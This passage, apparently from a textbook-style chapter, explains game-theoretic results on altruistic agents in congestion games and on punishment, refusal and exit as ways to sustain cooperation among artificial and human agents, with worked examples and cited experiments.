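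Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, proved a guarantee for a simple class of games with a finite number of agents. Each agent picks one resource from a list open to all, such as one of several servers, and the delay on each resource rises linearly with the number of users. If a share α of the agents is entirely altruistic and the rest entirely selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

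(4 − 2α)/(3 − α)

The bound falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the agents are altruists and to 1 when all of them are. It applies to pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random.

In general linear congestion games, an agent may need several resources at once, as a driver needs several stretches of road, and different agents may have different options. The worst case in these games gets worse as altruism increases. If every agent gives weight β to the total delay and 1 − β to its own, the bound on the worst case is (5 + 4β)/(2 + β), which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for complete altruists.

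An altruist turns down a move that would help itself if it would hurt others more. More arrangements are therefore stable, including bad ones that selfish agents would have broken up. Altruists can remain stuck in such an arrangement if they could escape only by moving together, as agents in the stag hunt keep gathering mushrooms. The best equilibrium tends to improve, though. Chen and colleagues' bound on the ratio of its cost to the optimal cost falls from 2 to 1 as β goes from 0 to 1.

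The remedy would be for altruists to decide together. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) studies how much collaboration altruistic agents need to outperform selfish ones in congestion games.

A mix of altruistic and selfish agents may also never reach an equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik (2009), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with two identical servers, three selfish agents and one altruist. A server's delay is 4 with one user, 8 with two and 9 with three. With two agents on each server, the total delay is 32. The altruist changes servers because that lowers the total to 31, with one agent waiting 4 and three waiting 9. One of the three selfish agents can then cut its own delay from 9 to 8 by switching servers, which restores two agents on each, and the altruist moves again. Four selfish agents would have stayed at two per server.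 Hoefer and Skopalik also proved that with linear delays, agents that keep making improving moves always reach an equilibrium.

### How altruists can increase the total delay

The cycling altruist at least does no harm to the total. Altruists on some road networks do, as Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, showed. "Nonatomic" means that there are so many cars that each one has a negligible effect on the rest. An altruist in this model chooses the route with the lowest marginal cost, which on a single road is

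marginal cost = *ℓ*(*x*) + *x* × *ℓ*′(*x*)

Here *x* is the traffic on the road, *ℓ*(*x*) is the delay, and *ℓ*′(*x*) is the rate at which the delay rises with traffic. The first term is the car's own delay, and the second is the delay it causes other cars. If every driver chose routes this way, traffic would reach the optimum on any network.

Brown's example needs only three parallel roads. Take the version with linear delays in which half the cars are self-driving and the other half have human drivers, who are selfish:

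- Road 1 always takes 2.
- Road 2 takes 2*x*, where *x* is the share of all traffic on it.
- Road 3 always takes 1, but self-driving cars may not use it.

If the self-driving cars are selfish too, they take Road 2, where half of all traffic produces a delay of 1. The human drivers take Road 3, where the delay is also 1. The average delay is 1, the lowest possible on this network.

If the self-driving cars are instead altruistic, they choose roads by how much they add to the total delay. A car on Road 2 has a delay of 1 and causes the others a further ½ × 2 = 1, so it adds 2. A car on Road 1 also adds 2, because its own delay is 2 and it delays nobody else. The altruistic cars are therefore willing to take Road 1. The human drivers can then move from Road 3 into the space left on Road 2, where the delay is again 1. Half the cars now have a delay of 2 and the other half a delay of 1, so the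 average delay is 1.5.

Nobody benefits from the altruists' longer journey. They avoid Road 2 to reduce delays for its users, but if they had stayed on it, those users would have taken Road 3 and been delayed just as long. Each altruist treats the human drivers' choices as fixed, so it does not foresee that they will move onto Road 2 in the altruists' place. A Stackelberg leader would foresee this and keep the self-driving cars on Road 2.

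In this version, both groups move although they are indifferent between two roads, but the harm also occurs when they strictly prefer to move. If Road 1 takes 1.9 and Road 3 takes 1.05, altruists strictly prefer Road 1, and human drivers strictly prefer Road 2 once the altruists have left. The average travel time still rises, from 1.05 to 1.45.

The harm depends on the size of the smaller group, because each wasted detour requires an altruist to leave Road 2 and a selfish driver to take the altruist's place. If only a tenth of the cars are altruistic, few make the detour, and if nine-tenths are, few selfish drivers are left to replace them. An even split allows the most wasted detours.

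The harm also grows with the steepness of the delays. If a road's delay is proportional to *x*ᵖ, an altruist's marginal cost is *p* + 1 times its own delay, so it will accept a detour up to *p* + 1 times as long. For delays that are polynomials of degree at most *p*, Brown proved that the total delay with altruists, divided by the total if all traffic were selfish, can be as high as

1 + *p* × (the share of altruists or of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller)

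and no higher. This holds for series-parallel networks, which are built up from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

On these networks, the presence of altruists never increases the total delay of the selfish drivers, so the altruists bear all the harm. Brown also proves that an altruist's delay is on average at most *p* + 1 times what it would have been in all-selfish traffic. If a fifth of the cars are altruistic and delays are linear (*p* = 1), total delay can rise by at most a fifth.

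With an even split, the maximum is 1 + *p*/2. Brown compares it with the price of anarchy for all-selfish traffic:

| Highest degree of delays (*p*) | Maximum harm from altruists, at an even split | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Shares of altruists at which the maximum harm is greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 31% to 69% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.90 | 30% to 70% |
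| 4 | 3 | 2.15 | 29% to 71% |

The claim in Brown's title concerns these worst cases, which occur on different networks. It does not mean that a partly altruistic population does worse than a selfish one on a typical road network. The result also applies to road tolls equal to the delay that a car causes others, because such tolls give selfish drivers the same incentives as altruists. These tolls can do the same harm if some drivers ignore them.

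### Conditions that rule out harm

Brown's example depends on Road 3 being closed to self-driving cars. If they could use it, they would choose it over Road 1, since it takes half as long and an extra car there delays nobody. The average travel time would stay at 1.

Hill and Brown (2024) proved in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that replacing some selfish drivers with altruists never increases total delay on a series-parallel network if two requirements hold. Altruists and selfish drivers must have access to the same routes, and every route that the roads make possible must be open. The theorem applies when delays are polynomials with no negative coefficients and each driver is either fully selfish or fully altruistic.

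The second requirement matters even when everyone faces the same restrictions. Suppose drivers can go through a junction or use a bypass that always takes 3. They reach the junction by road *a*, whose delay equals its traffic, or road *b*, which always takes 1. They leave it by road *c*, which always takes 1, or road *d*, whose delay equals its traffic. Nobody may turn from *b* into *c*.

If two units of selfish traffic make the trip, one can take *a* and *c* and the other *b* and *d*. Each has a delay of 2, so the total is 4. If one unit is altruistic, its marginal cost on *a* and *c* is 3, because it adds 1 to the delay of the others on *a*. This is no better than the bypass, so it may take the bypass. The selfish unit then takes *a* and *d*, still with a delay of 2, and the total rises to 5, as in Hill and Brown's example. Roads *b* and *c* are now empty, and the altruists could use them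 to get through in 2 without delaying anybody if the turn between them were open.

In both examples, selfish drivers fill the space that altruists leave and abandon roads that the altruists cannot use. Hill and Brown's conditions guarantee that altruists can use the abandoned roads. These conditions are hard for a real city to meet, because most street grids are not series-parallel. On other networks, altruists can do harm even if every route is open to every driver.

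Outside traffic, a different condition applies. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study large populations in which everyone has the same two actions and agents meet at random. Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *S* the payoff of a lone cooperator and *T* that of a lone defector. If a share *u* cooperates, average welfare is

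*W*(*u*) = (*R* + *P* − *S* − *T*)*u*² + (*S* + *T* − 2*P*)*u* + *P*

Altruists can do harm only if this function is convex, meaning *R* + *P* is greater than *S* + *T*. Cooperation then helps little unless it is widespread, and the first cooperators may lower the average.

Hill and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs *R* = 21, *P* = 20, *T* = 22 and *S* = 1. Selfish agents all defect and get 20. If half the population is altruistic and cooperates, the cooperators average 11 and the defectors 21, so the overall average is 16. No altruist would switch to defecting alone, because one fewer cooperator would lower the average slightly. If all the altruists defected, the average would return to 20.

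The harm occurs only when altruists make up a large share of the population. Below about 47 per cent, they cannot sustain cooperation in this game, so they defect like everyone else. Above about 94 per cent, the average is higher than 20 if they all cooperate.

Brown's 2020 result does not contradict this theorem, which covers only games in which everyone has the same two actions. Brown's example has three roads, one of them closed to altruists. Total delay on these roads is a convex function of traffic, so welfare, its negative, is concave. Altruists still do harm. In both lines of work, altruists do no harm when there are two roads that everyone may use.

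The running game meets the condition for safety. *R* + *P* is −3 and *S* + *T* is 0, so welfare is concave:

*W*(*u*) = −3*u*² + 10*u* − 5

Hill and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative, but adding 10 to every payoff satisfies this assumption without changing anyone's choices. In the running game, average welfare rises with every additional cooperator, from −5 with none to 2 when all cooperate. Welfare-maximisers therefore always help the system, even while they lose money for their principals and selection drives them out.

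## Punishment as a deterrent

A welfare-maximising agent in the running game keeps cooperating with a defector, so a self-interested partner has no reason to stop defecting. A designer can create one by programming some agents to punish defectors, that is, to lower their payoffs. If the other agents know about the threat, they may cooperate just to protect their own payoffs.

### Punishers in the warehouse

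Brafman and Tennenholtz worked out this idea for the shared warehouse. They borrowed control engineering's distinction between events the engineer can control and events the engineer can't, and applied it to agents. A designer writes the code of the controllable agents and can influence the uncontrollable ones only through what the controllable agents do.

In their example, one designer sets rules for warehouse robots, such as putting tools back, and expects other designers' robots to follow them. This works until a new designer, whose bosses want better performance, builds a robot that ignores the rules whenever doing so saves time. The rules even help him, because he can use them to predict how the other robots will behave. He has worked this out in advance, so the robot itself does not have to be clever.

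Brafman and Tennenholtz propose turning some of the first designer's robots into punishers. A punisher obeys the rules until it sees or hears that another agent has broken them, then does whatever lowers the offender's payoff most, even if this also lowers its own. The designer makes this behaviour unchangeable and tells every other designer about it. If there are enough punishers, a robot that breaks the rules gets a lower payoff than one that obeys. A rational new designer therefore builds an obedient robot, and the punishers never have to act.

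### How many punishers the running game needs

In the running example, the rule is to cooperate. The designer's agents are either conformers, which cooperate with everyone, or punishers, which defect against any agent that has broken the rule. An agent that obeys gets 2 against either type. An agent that always defects gets 10 against a conformer, 8 more than by obeying, and −5 against a punisher, 7 less.

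Suppose agents meet at random and a share *q* of the designer's agents are punishers. A lone defector does worse than an obedient agent if

10(1 − *q*) − 5*q* < 2, which means *q* > 8/15

Punishers must therefore outnumber conformers by more than 8 to 7, making up over 53 per cent of the designer's agents. A designer with 15 agents needs nine punishers, because with eight a newcomer would earn exactly 2 either way.

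The ratio stays the same with several defectors, provided they average 2 each when they meet one another. If they also defect against each other, they lose 7 in those meetings too, and fewer punishers are needed.

Punishers are harder to program because they have to detect offences and change their behaviour in response, so Brafman and Tennenholtz looked for the smallest number needed to deter defection instead of making every agent a punisher. In general, the required share of punishers is the gain from defecting divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from punishment. Raising the loss a punisher can inflict from 7 to 14 would lower the share from 53 to 36 per cent.

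To find the harshest punishment, Brafman and Tennenholtz replace the punisher's own payoffs with the other agent's payoffs, multiplied by −1. The result is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. For the running game, the punisher's new payoffs are:

| | Offender cooperates | Offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher cooperates** | −2 | −10 |
| **Punisher defects** | 10 | 5 |

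The punisher does better by defecting whatever the offender does, and the offender then limits the damage by defecting too. The equilibrium value is 5, so the offender gets −5. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the punisher's equilibrium strategy in this zero-sum game is always the harshest available. It holds the offender to at most the equilibrium payoff, and the offender can guarantee itself at least that much against any other punishing strategy by playing its own equilibrium strategy. If the two agents have different roles, the designer solves one such game for each role.

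The harshest punishment is sometimes a random one. Suppose an offender wants to use either of two loading bays and a punisher can block only one. If the punisher always blocks the same bay, the offender uses the other. If the punisher picks a bay at random each time, the offender is blocked half the time, whichever bay it tries.

The choice of rule also affects how many punishers the designer needs. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a version of the game in which mutual cooperation pays each agent 0 instead of 2. The total is then 0 whether both agents cooperate or only one does, so a rule that has one agent cooperate and the other defect is as efficient as universal cooperation. It is also as fair if agents take each role equally often. But it gives them less reason to cheat, because the agent told to defect already gets its highest payoff and the other can only cut its loss from 10 to 5.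 By their formula, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the other agents under universal cooperation, but the threshold falls to one-third when only one agent in each pair has to cooperate.

### Repeated rounds with the same partner

A single punisher can be enough if it meets the same partner again and again. Suppose A and B play the running game repeatedly, and each gives the next round a weight of δ relative to the current one. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects gets 10 once and −5 in every later round. Defecting does not pay if

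2/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 − 5δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

2 ≥ 10(1 − δ) − 5δ, which means δ ≥ (10 − 2)/(10 + 5) = 8/15

This is the inequality for punishers in a market, with δ in place of *q*. In the market, a share *q* of the defector's meetings are with punishers. In the repeated game, later rounds make up a share δ of the total weight, and the defector suffers punishment in all of them. (The only difference is that the market condition is strict, because it requires the defector to do worse and not merely no better.)

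If the chance of another round is δ, an agent can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds. That number must be at least 8/7, the ratio of punishers to conformers.

A punishment that lasts for ever is severe, especially after a mistake. The agents could instead defect for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating, but shorter punishments only deter agents that are more patient:

| Rounds of mutual defection after an offence | Lowest δ at which defecting does not pay |
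|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0.53 |

One round of punishment is never enough to deter an offender, who gains 8 from the offence and loses only 7 from the punishment. All these figures assume that an offender cannot escape punishment by leaving or finding another partner.

### Bad outcomes that punishment makes stable

According to the folk theorem, threats of punishment can make any possible combination of average payoffs an equilibrium of a repeated game, as long as the agents are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. That lowest payoff is −5 for each agent in the running game.

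Mutual cooperation, at 2 each, is one of these combinations. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. There are many others, some of them very unequal. For instance, A might cooperate in every round while B alternates between cooperating and defecting, with both defecting forever if either departs from the pattern. A then averages −4 and B averages 6. A accepts this because mutual defection would bring −5, and the arrangement is stable if δ is at least about 0.92. The total is 2 per round, half of what mutual cooperation would bring.

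The same threat of punishment can therefore sustain a good arrangement or a bad one, and it does not determine which one the agents reach. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, note that human norms backed by punishment can preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate against groups of people. Other norms are "silly rules" that do no direct good or harm. Their learning agents observe which behaviour the group punishes and get a built-in reward for punishing the same things. This reward magnifies patterns that arise by chance early in training. In two test games the agents acquired norms that reduced free-riding, but the norm a group settled on was not always the best one available.

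A designer who controls the punishers has the advantage of choosing the rule they enforce. If several designers bring their own punishers, the designers may first have to agree on what counts as an offence.

### Punishing an agent that learns

The calculations so far assume an agent that works out the consequences of defecting before it acts. Many programs instead learn from the rewards they receive. In 1996, Brafman and Tennenholtz ran early experiments in which a "teacher" agent tried to get a simple learning program, the "student", to cooperate. The two played a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each got 10 if both cooperated and −6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 13 and the other got −13.

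The teacher's main strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's previous move. It worked badly on a student that kept only a running average of the immediate rewards for each action. When this student defected against a cooperating teacher, it got 13 and raised its estimate of defection. The teacher then defected in the next round. If the student had gone back to cooperating by then, it got −13 and lowered its estimate of cooperation, so the punishment for defecting counted against cooperating. A teacher that defected only after the student had defected twice in a row did somewhat better, but its results were still disappointing.

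Such a student could be taught in other ways. Brafman and Tennenholtz also gave a teacher full knowledge of the student's estimates and computed the teacher's best reply to each of about 40,000 possible states of those estimates. If the student chose its actions with little randomness, this teacher got it to cooperate almost all the time. But in an open system, a designer rarely knows another agent's internal state in such detail.

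Tit-for-tat did much better with a student that remembered the last round and valued future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 (the learner's equivalent of δ). This student could learn that defection leads to a bad next round. It cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time when it experimented often enough, but when it experimented little, tit-for-tat was less effective than a teacher that was another copy of the student.

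Brafman and Tennenholtz also devised an index to predict from the payoffs whether tit-for-tat would work on a student of this kind. For a student that still cooperates half the time, it compares the rewards for cooperating and defecting over the current round and the next. In their tests, cooperation rates were almost always below 20 per cent if the index was negative and mostly above 65 per cent if it was over 8. In between, tit-for-tat did not succeed. For the running game, the index is 27δ − 13, which exceeds 8 only if δ is above 0.78. So a learner may need to be considerably more patient than a fully rational agent, for which a δ of 0.53 is enough.

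### Agents that learn to punish

In those experiments only the student learned, while the designer decided how the teacher would punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, studied whether agents will learn to punish each other. They trained groups of five agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could punish after each round and had to learn whom to punish, if anyone. In some groups an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), in others an agent from a different pair (third-party punishment), and in others both.

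An agent that punished another lost 10, and the target lost 3. Punishing a defector also earned the punisher a reward of 7 in one version of the experiment and 12 in the other, so the punisher lost 3 overall in the first version and gained 2 in the second. An agent that punished a cooperator lost the full 10 in both versions.

When punishing a defector lowered the punisher's payoff by a net 3, no group learned to punish and every group ended in defection, even if agents had public reputations and could choose their partners. When punishing raised the payoff by a net 2, every group learned to cooperate. The pattern was broadly similar in groups of up to 30 agents.

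Under direct punishment, agents in most groups often punished cooperators early in training, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 of the 2,000 training episodes, they began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable. Cooperation rose quickly from around episode 350, then levelled off because once there were few defectors, those remaining faced little risk of punishment.

The net gain of 2 is a generous assumption. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to legal systems that let an enforcer take an offender's property. But the offender in their game loses only 3, while the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 must come from somewhere else.

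Tang, Kong and colleagues (*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, 2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that punishing directly benefits the punisher. In their method, punishing always reduces the punisher's reward, but agents do not choose whether to punish. Each agent first trains a neural network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce the first agent's reward. If the other agent takes an action that the network rates as more probable than average, the first agent counts it as a defection and imposes a penalty, which is larger for worse defections. If past penalties have not reduced an agent's defections, the others penalise it less often, so they lose less reward.

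Tang and colleagues calculated the fine needed to make contributing worthwhile in a public goods game, a social dilemma for groups. Each of five agents can keep 1 unit or put it into a common pot. The contents of the pot are tripled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its unit and loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor more than 0.1, the total fine exceeds 0.4 and the agent does better by contributing. In simulations, the agents needed somewhat larger fines. A fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every cost to the punisher tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

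They also tried the method in four games in which agents move around a map. The table shows the group's total reward with the full method, with an untrained network for detecting defections, and with a fixed probability of punishment.

| Game | Full method | Untrained detection | Fixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game (2 agents) | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift (4 agents) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
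| Stag hunt (4 agents) | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging (12 agents) | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Punishment was of little use unless agents could tell what counted as a defection. Adjusting the probability of punishment made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. The adjustment was useful against opponents that defected regardless, because fining them further would have been a waste.

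A weakness of this method is its definition of defection, which covers any action that hurts the observer more than the alternatives would, whether or not it is bad for the group. For example, a firm that lowers its prices hurts its competitors, so agents using this method might learn to punish it. Tang and colleagues caution that they have tested the method only in relatively simple environments.

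### Leaving punishment to others

Tang and colleagues' agents punish because they follow a formula. A developer in an open system could remove the formula, avoid the burden of punishing and still benefit from the order that other developers' agents maintain. Economists call this second-order free riding, where an agent cooperates but leaves the punishing to others.

This is less of a problem in the running game, where an agent punishes a defector by defecting too. The punisher loses 5, while a conformer would lose 10, so an agent that knows its partner will defect has its own reason to punish. But the punishment lowers the system's total payoff from 0 to −10.

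Punishment can stop deterring defection because staying ready to punish lowers an agent's payoff. Suppose that keeping track of other agents' offences reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.1 per round. As long as everyone cooperates, a conformer earns 2 and a punisher 1.9, so owners gradually replace their punishers with conformers. When the share of punishers drops below 8/15, defecting again yields a higher payoff than cooperating. A designer who controls all the punishers can keep them running, but competing developers cannot count on each other to do so.

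In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues simulated ten agents harvesting a shared resource that grew back over time, like fish in a lake. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish others that took more than an agreed limit. When the experimenters disabled punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster and the resource ran out sooner than in groups that kept punishment. These agents followed fixed rules. Gupta and colleagues did not disable punishment in their experiments with language models, so it remains unclear whether those agents would react the same way.

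One proposed solution is to punish agents that fail to punish, but then somebody has to punish those who neglect this second duty, and so on without end. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention that having everyone pay into a punishment fund before the game begins would stop the regress. Anyone who does not pay is then easy to identify, even if nobody has defected yet. This is close to an institution that sets and collects fines. Another solution is to reward punishers with a good reputation, but in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment that was not enough to make up for a net cost of 3. Vinitsky and colleagues build the motive to punish into the agent, which works only if developers choose to include it.

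People often punish others even when they don't profit from it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units of money. Every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group received 1.6 in total. In half the rounds, players could then pay to punish one another, and each unit they spent took 3 from the target. A player who contributed nothing kept 12 units more than if they had contributed everything, so the others could cancel that gain by spending 4 units between them.

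The groups changed after every round and no two players met twice, so nobody could benefit later from punishing someone. Even so, 84 per cent of the players punished at least once. About three-quarters of players contributed 15 units or more in the last round with punishment, while about three-quarters contributed 5 or less in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders, a motive that a self-interested program lacks unless its developer builds it in.

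### Believing the threat

A threat of punishment deters an agent only if the agent expects it to be carried out. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the designer makes the punishing behaviour unchangeable and that everyone knows this. That knowledge is hard to guarantee in an open system, where an agent's internals are not public. A developer can claim that its agents punish even if they do not. Publishing the code helps only if others can check that the agents run it.

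Other agents can still learn about a threat from experience. Vinitsky and colleagues let their agents see every punishment in the group, as if they shared a database, and suggest that self-driving cars could keep such a record of who honked at whom and why. Agents could then infer what the group punishes without seeing anyone's code. However, building this reputation record requires some agents to offend and others to punish them, which Brafman and Tennenholtz's ideal version avoids.

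An agent may also be unwilling to keep punishing after an offence. In the running game, each round of mutual defection leaves both agents 7 worse off than cooperation would, so both would gain by returning to cooperation immediately. An offender that expects this to happen after one round will defect, because it gains 8 from the offence and loses only 7 from the punishment. Punishment therefore works only if the punisher can be relied on to refuse a reconciliation that would benefit it. A program may be better at this than a person, because it will continue for as long as its code requires. But its owner bears the losses from continued conflict and may change the code.

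The threat is at least consistent in the running game. If A expects B to defect in every round of the punishment, A's best reply is to defect as well, and the same goes for B. Where punishment is a separate action that lowers the punisher's own payoff, as in the experiments with fines, punishing is no longer the best reply, and the punisher needs some further reason to do it.

### Punishing the wrong agent

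Punishment can also hit agents that cooperated, sometimes because of a mistake. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection once in 100 rounds and responds by defecting for ever, cooperation will last only about 100 rounds on average, even if neither agent means to defect first. Shorter punishments limit the damage from errors, but they deter only more patient agents, as the figures for the running game show.

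Learning agents may punish cooperators because they have not yet learned to distinguish them from defectors. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, groups with third-party punishment never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Cooperation had spread so quickly that the agents met few defectors and got too little practice in telling them from cooperators. A badly chosen reward can also lead agents to punish cooperators. Tang and colleagues compared their method with several others, one of which gave agents a bonus for punishing. In the Coin Game, the agents given this bonus ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

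People sometimes punish cooperators on purpose. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a public goods game with the same payoffs in 16 cities around the world. This time the groups stayed together for ten rounds. When players could punish, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In every city, players punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they also often punished those who had contributed as much or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. Contributions tended to be lower where this second kind of punishment was common.

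Even well-aimed punishment may not make a group better off, because both the punisher and the target lose earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and Rand, 2025) tested 360 variations of a public goods game on 7,100 people. Allowing punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. No single feature of the game explained the difference. For example, how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment depended on whether players could communicate.

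Dasgupta and Musolesi found a similar gap between cooperation and welfare among learning agents. Groups with both direct and third-party punishment cooperated most, but they earned the lowest total reward because they had twice as many opportunities for wrongful punishment. The groups that earned most used direct punishment with a choice of partners, although about a tenth of their members kept defecting. A designer who wants high total welfare should therefore measure it directly rather than assume that the most cooperative system has the most.

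## Withholding action: refusing, leaving and choosing partners

Each act of punishment usually harms both sides. An agent that meets a defector can often lose less by having nothing more to do with it. Withholding action means not doing something that would benefit the other agent. In the shared warehouse, other firms' robots might stop fetching parts for a robot that never returns its tools.

Punishment can leave a defector worse off than if it had never met the other agent, whereas withholding only deprives it of what it would have gained from further dealings. In the running game, the offender gets −5 if the other agent punishes it by defecting, and 0 if the other agent refuses to play. The two responses have the same effect in games where mutual defection is worth the same as staying apart, as when two neighbours stop doing each other favours.

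An agent often loses little by withholding action. If A expects B to defect, A gets −10 by cooperating, −5 by punishing and 0 by refusing to play. Refusing is best for A, so A needs no special motive to do it, and the problem of agents leaving the punishing to others does not arise. A gives up the 2 per round it could have earned if B had reformed, but it loses nothing if it can find another partner that cooperates.

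An agent can refuse one exchange but stay open to the next, or it can leave for good. It can also switch to another partner, which rewards the partner it picks. A whole group can exclude a defector. This cuts the defector off from all its partners at once, but somebody has to decide whom to exclude and be able to keep them out. That is simple on a platform with an owner. Amazon, for example, needed nobody's agreement to block Meta's shopping agent.

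### The running game with an exit

Suppose each agent can stay out of a round, and both get 0 if either does.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A defects** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from −5 to 0 by staying out. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium either, because an agent still gains 8 by defecting against a cooperator. In a single round, every equilibrium leaves both agents with 0, so the option to stay out raises each agent's payoff by 5 compared with mutual defection but does not get them to cooperate.

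Repetition changes this. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on refuses to play with it. A defector gets 10 once and 0 in every later round, so defecting does not pay if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ (10 − 2)/(10 − 0) = 0.8

Permanent punishment required only 8/15, or about 0.53. Both responses must outweigh the same gain of 8, but a round of refusal lowers the defector's payoff by 2, while a round of mutual defection lowers it by 7. Refusal therefore deters only agents that expect at least four more rounds.

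Temporary refusals are weaker still. Refusing for four rounds reduces the defector's payoff by less than 8 if the defector discounts the future at all, so four rounds are never enough to deter defection. Refusing for five rounds deters it if δ is at least 0.93, and refusing for ten rounds does if δ is at least 0.82.

Refusing also takes more agents than punishing in a market where agents meet at random. If a share *q* of the designer's agents refuse to deal with known defectors and the rest cooperate with everyone, a defector averages 10(1 − *q*). It would get 2 by obeying, so defecting leaves it worse off only if *q* is above 0.8. A designer with 15 agents therefore needs 13 that refuse, whereas nine punishers would be enough.

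### The outside option as a floor under punishment

The lower threshold for punishment applies only if the offender stays to be punished. Suppose B has defected and knows that A will now defect in every round. B can stay and get −5 each time, or leave and get 0, so it leaves. If an agent is free to leave, a threat cannot hold it to less than it would get by leaving. The worst A can impose on B is therefore 0 per round, which raises the threshold for punishment to 0.8, the same as for refusal.

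In general, the threshold is 8/(10 − *v*), where *v* is the most an offender can secure per round after its offence. If the offender can leave, *v* is its outside option or −5, whichever is higher.

| Offender's outside option | Lowest δ at which defecting does not pay |
|---|---|
| −5 or less | 0.53 |
| −2 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 or more | None |

An agent with good options elsewhere is therefore hard to deter with any threat. A designer who controls the exit can restore some of the deterrent by delaying departures. If an offender must play one more round before it can leave, it suffers one punishment, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.69.

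Where nobody can leave, punishment remains a stronger threat than refusing to deal. Firms that draw water from the same lake affect one another even if they do no business together, and a firm with no other source of water cannot leave. An overuser may lose nothing if the other firms refuse to deal with it, but a fine or retaliation would still harm it.

Free exit also rules out some of the bad arrangements that punishment can hold in place. In the earlier example where A always cooperates and B cooperates only every other round, A averages −4 and accepts this because the alternative is −5, but A will leave if it can get 0 by doing so.

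Wilson and Wu, in *At-Will Relationships*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an option to walk away, and varied how much that option was worth. When both partners shared an outside option, its value hardly affected cooperation rates. But whether players responded to defection by defecting or by walking away did depend on individual rationality, in the economists' sense. The formula gives only how patient players must be for cooperation to last. These players could have been patient enough throughout, so cooperation need not have fallen as leaving became more attractive.

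### Optional participation in groups

In a group, a member that stops contributing because one other member cheats also hurts everyone who contributed. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) asked whether an option to stay out would help even if nobody could identify the defectors.

In their model, *N* agents at a time, drawn at random from a large population, get the chance to play a public goods game. Cooperators join and contribute 1 unit, defectors join and contribute nothing, and "loners" stay out for a fixed payoff σ. The contributions grow by a factor *r*, and all participants share the result equally. With *S* participants, of whom *n*(c) cooperate,

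a defector gets *r* × *n*(c)/*S*

a cooperator gets *r* × *n*(c)/*S* − 1

The payoff σ for staying out has to satisfy 0 < σ < *r* − 1. Staying out is then better than joining a group of defectors, who get 0, but worse than joining a group of cooperators, who get *r* − 1 each. The payoffs in the running game with an exit have the same order, since 0 lies between −5 and 2.

The population cycles between the three strategies. When most agents cooperate, defectors do best and spread. Once defectors are common, agents do better by staying out, so loners spread. When most agents are loners, the groups that form are small, and in a group smaller than *r*, a contributor gets back more than it puts in. If *r* is 3 and only two agents join, a cooperator gets 2 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a defector, while a defector gets 1.5 with a cooperator and 0 with another defector. Cooperating is better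 with either partner, so cooperators spread and the groups grow until defectors do better again.

If *r* is 2 or less, cooperating earns no more than defecting, even in a pair. Cooperation then appears only in short bursts between long periods in which almost everyone stays out. The running game resembles this case because its smallest group is a pair, and defecting earns more there.

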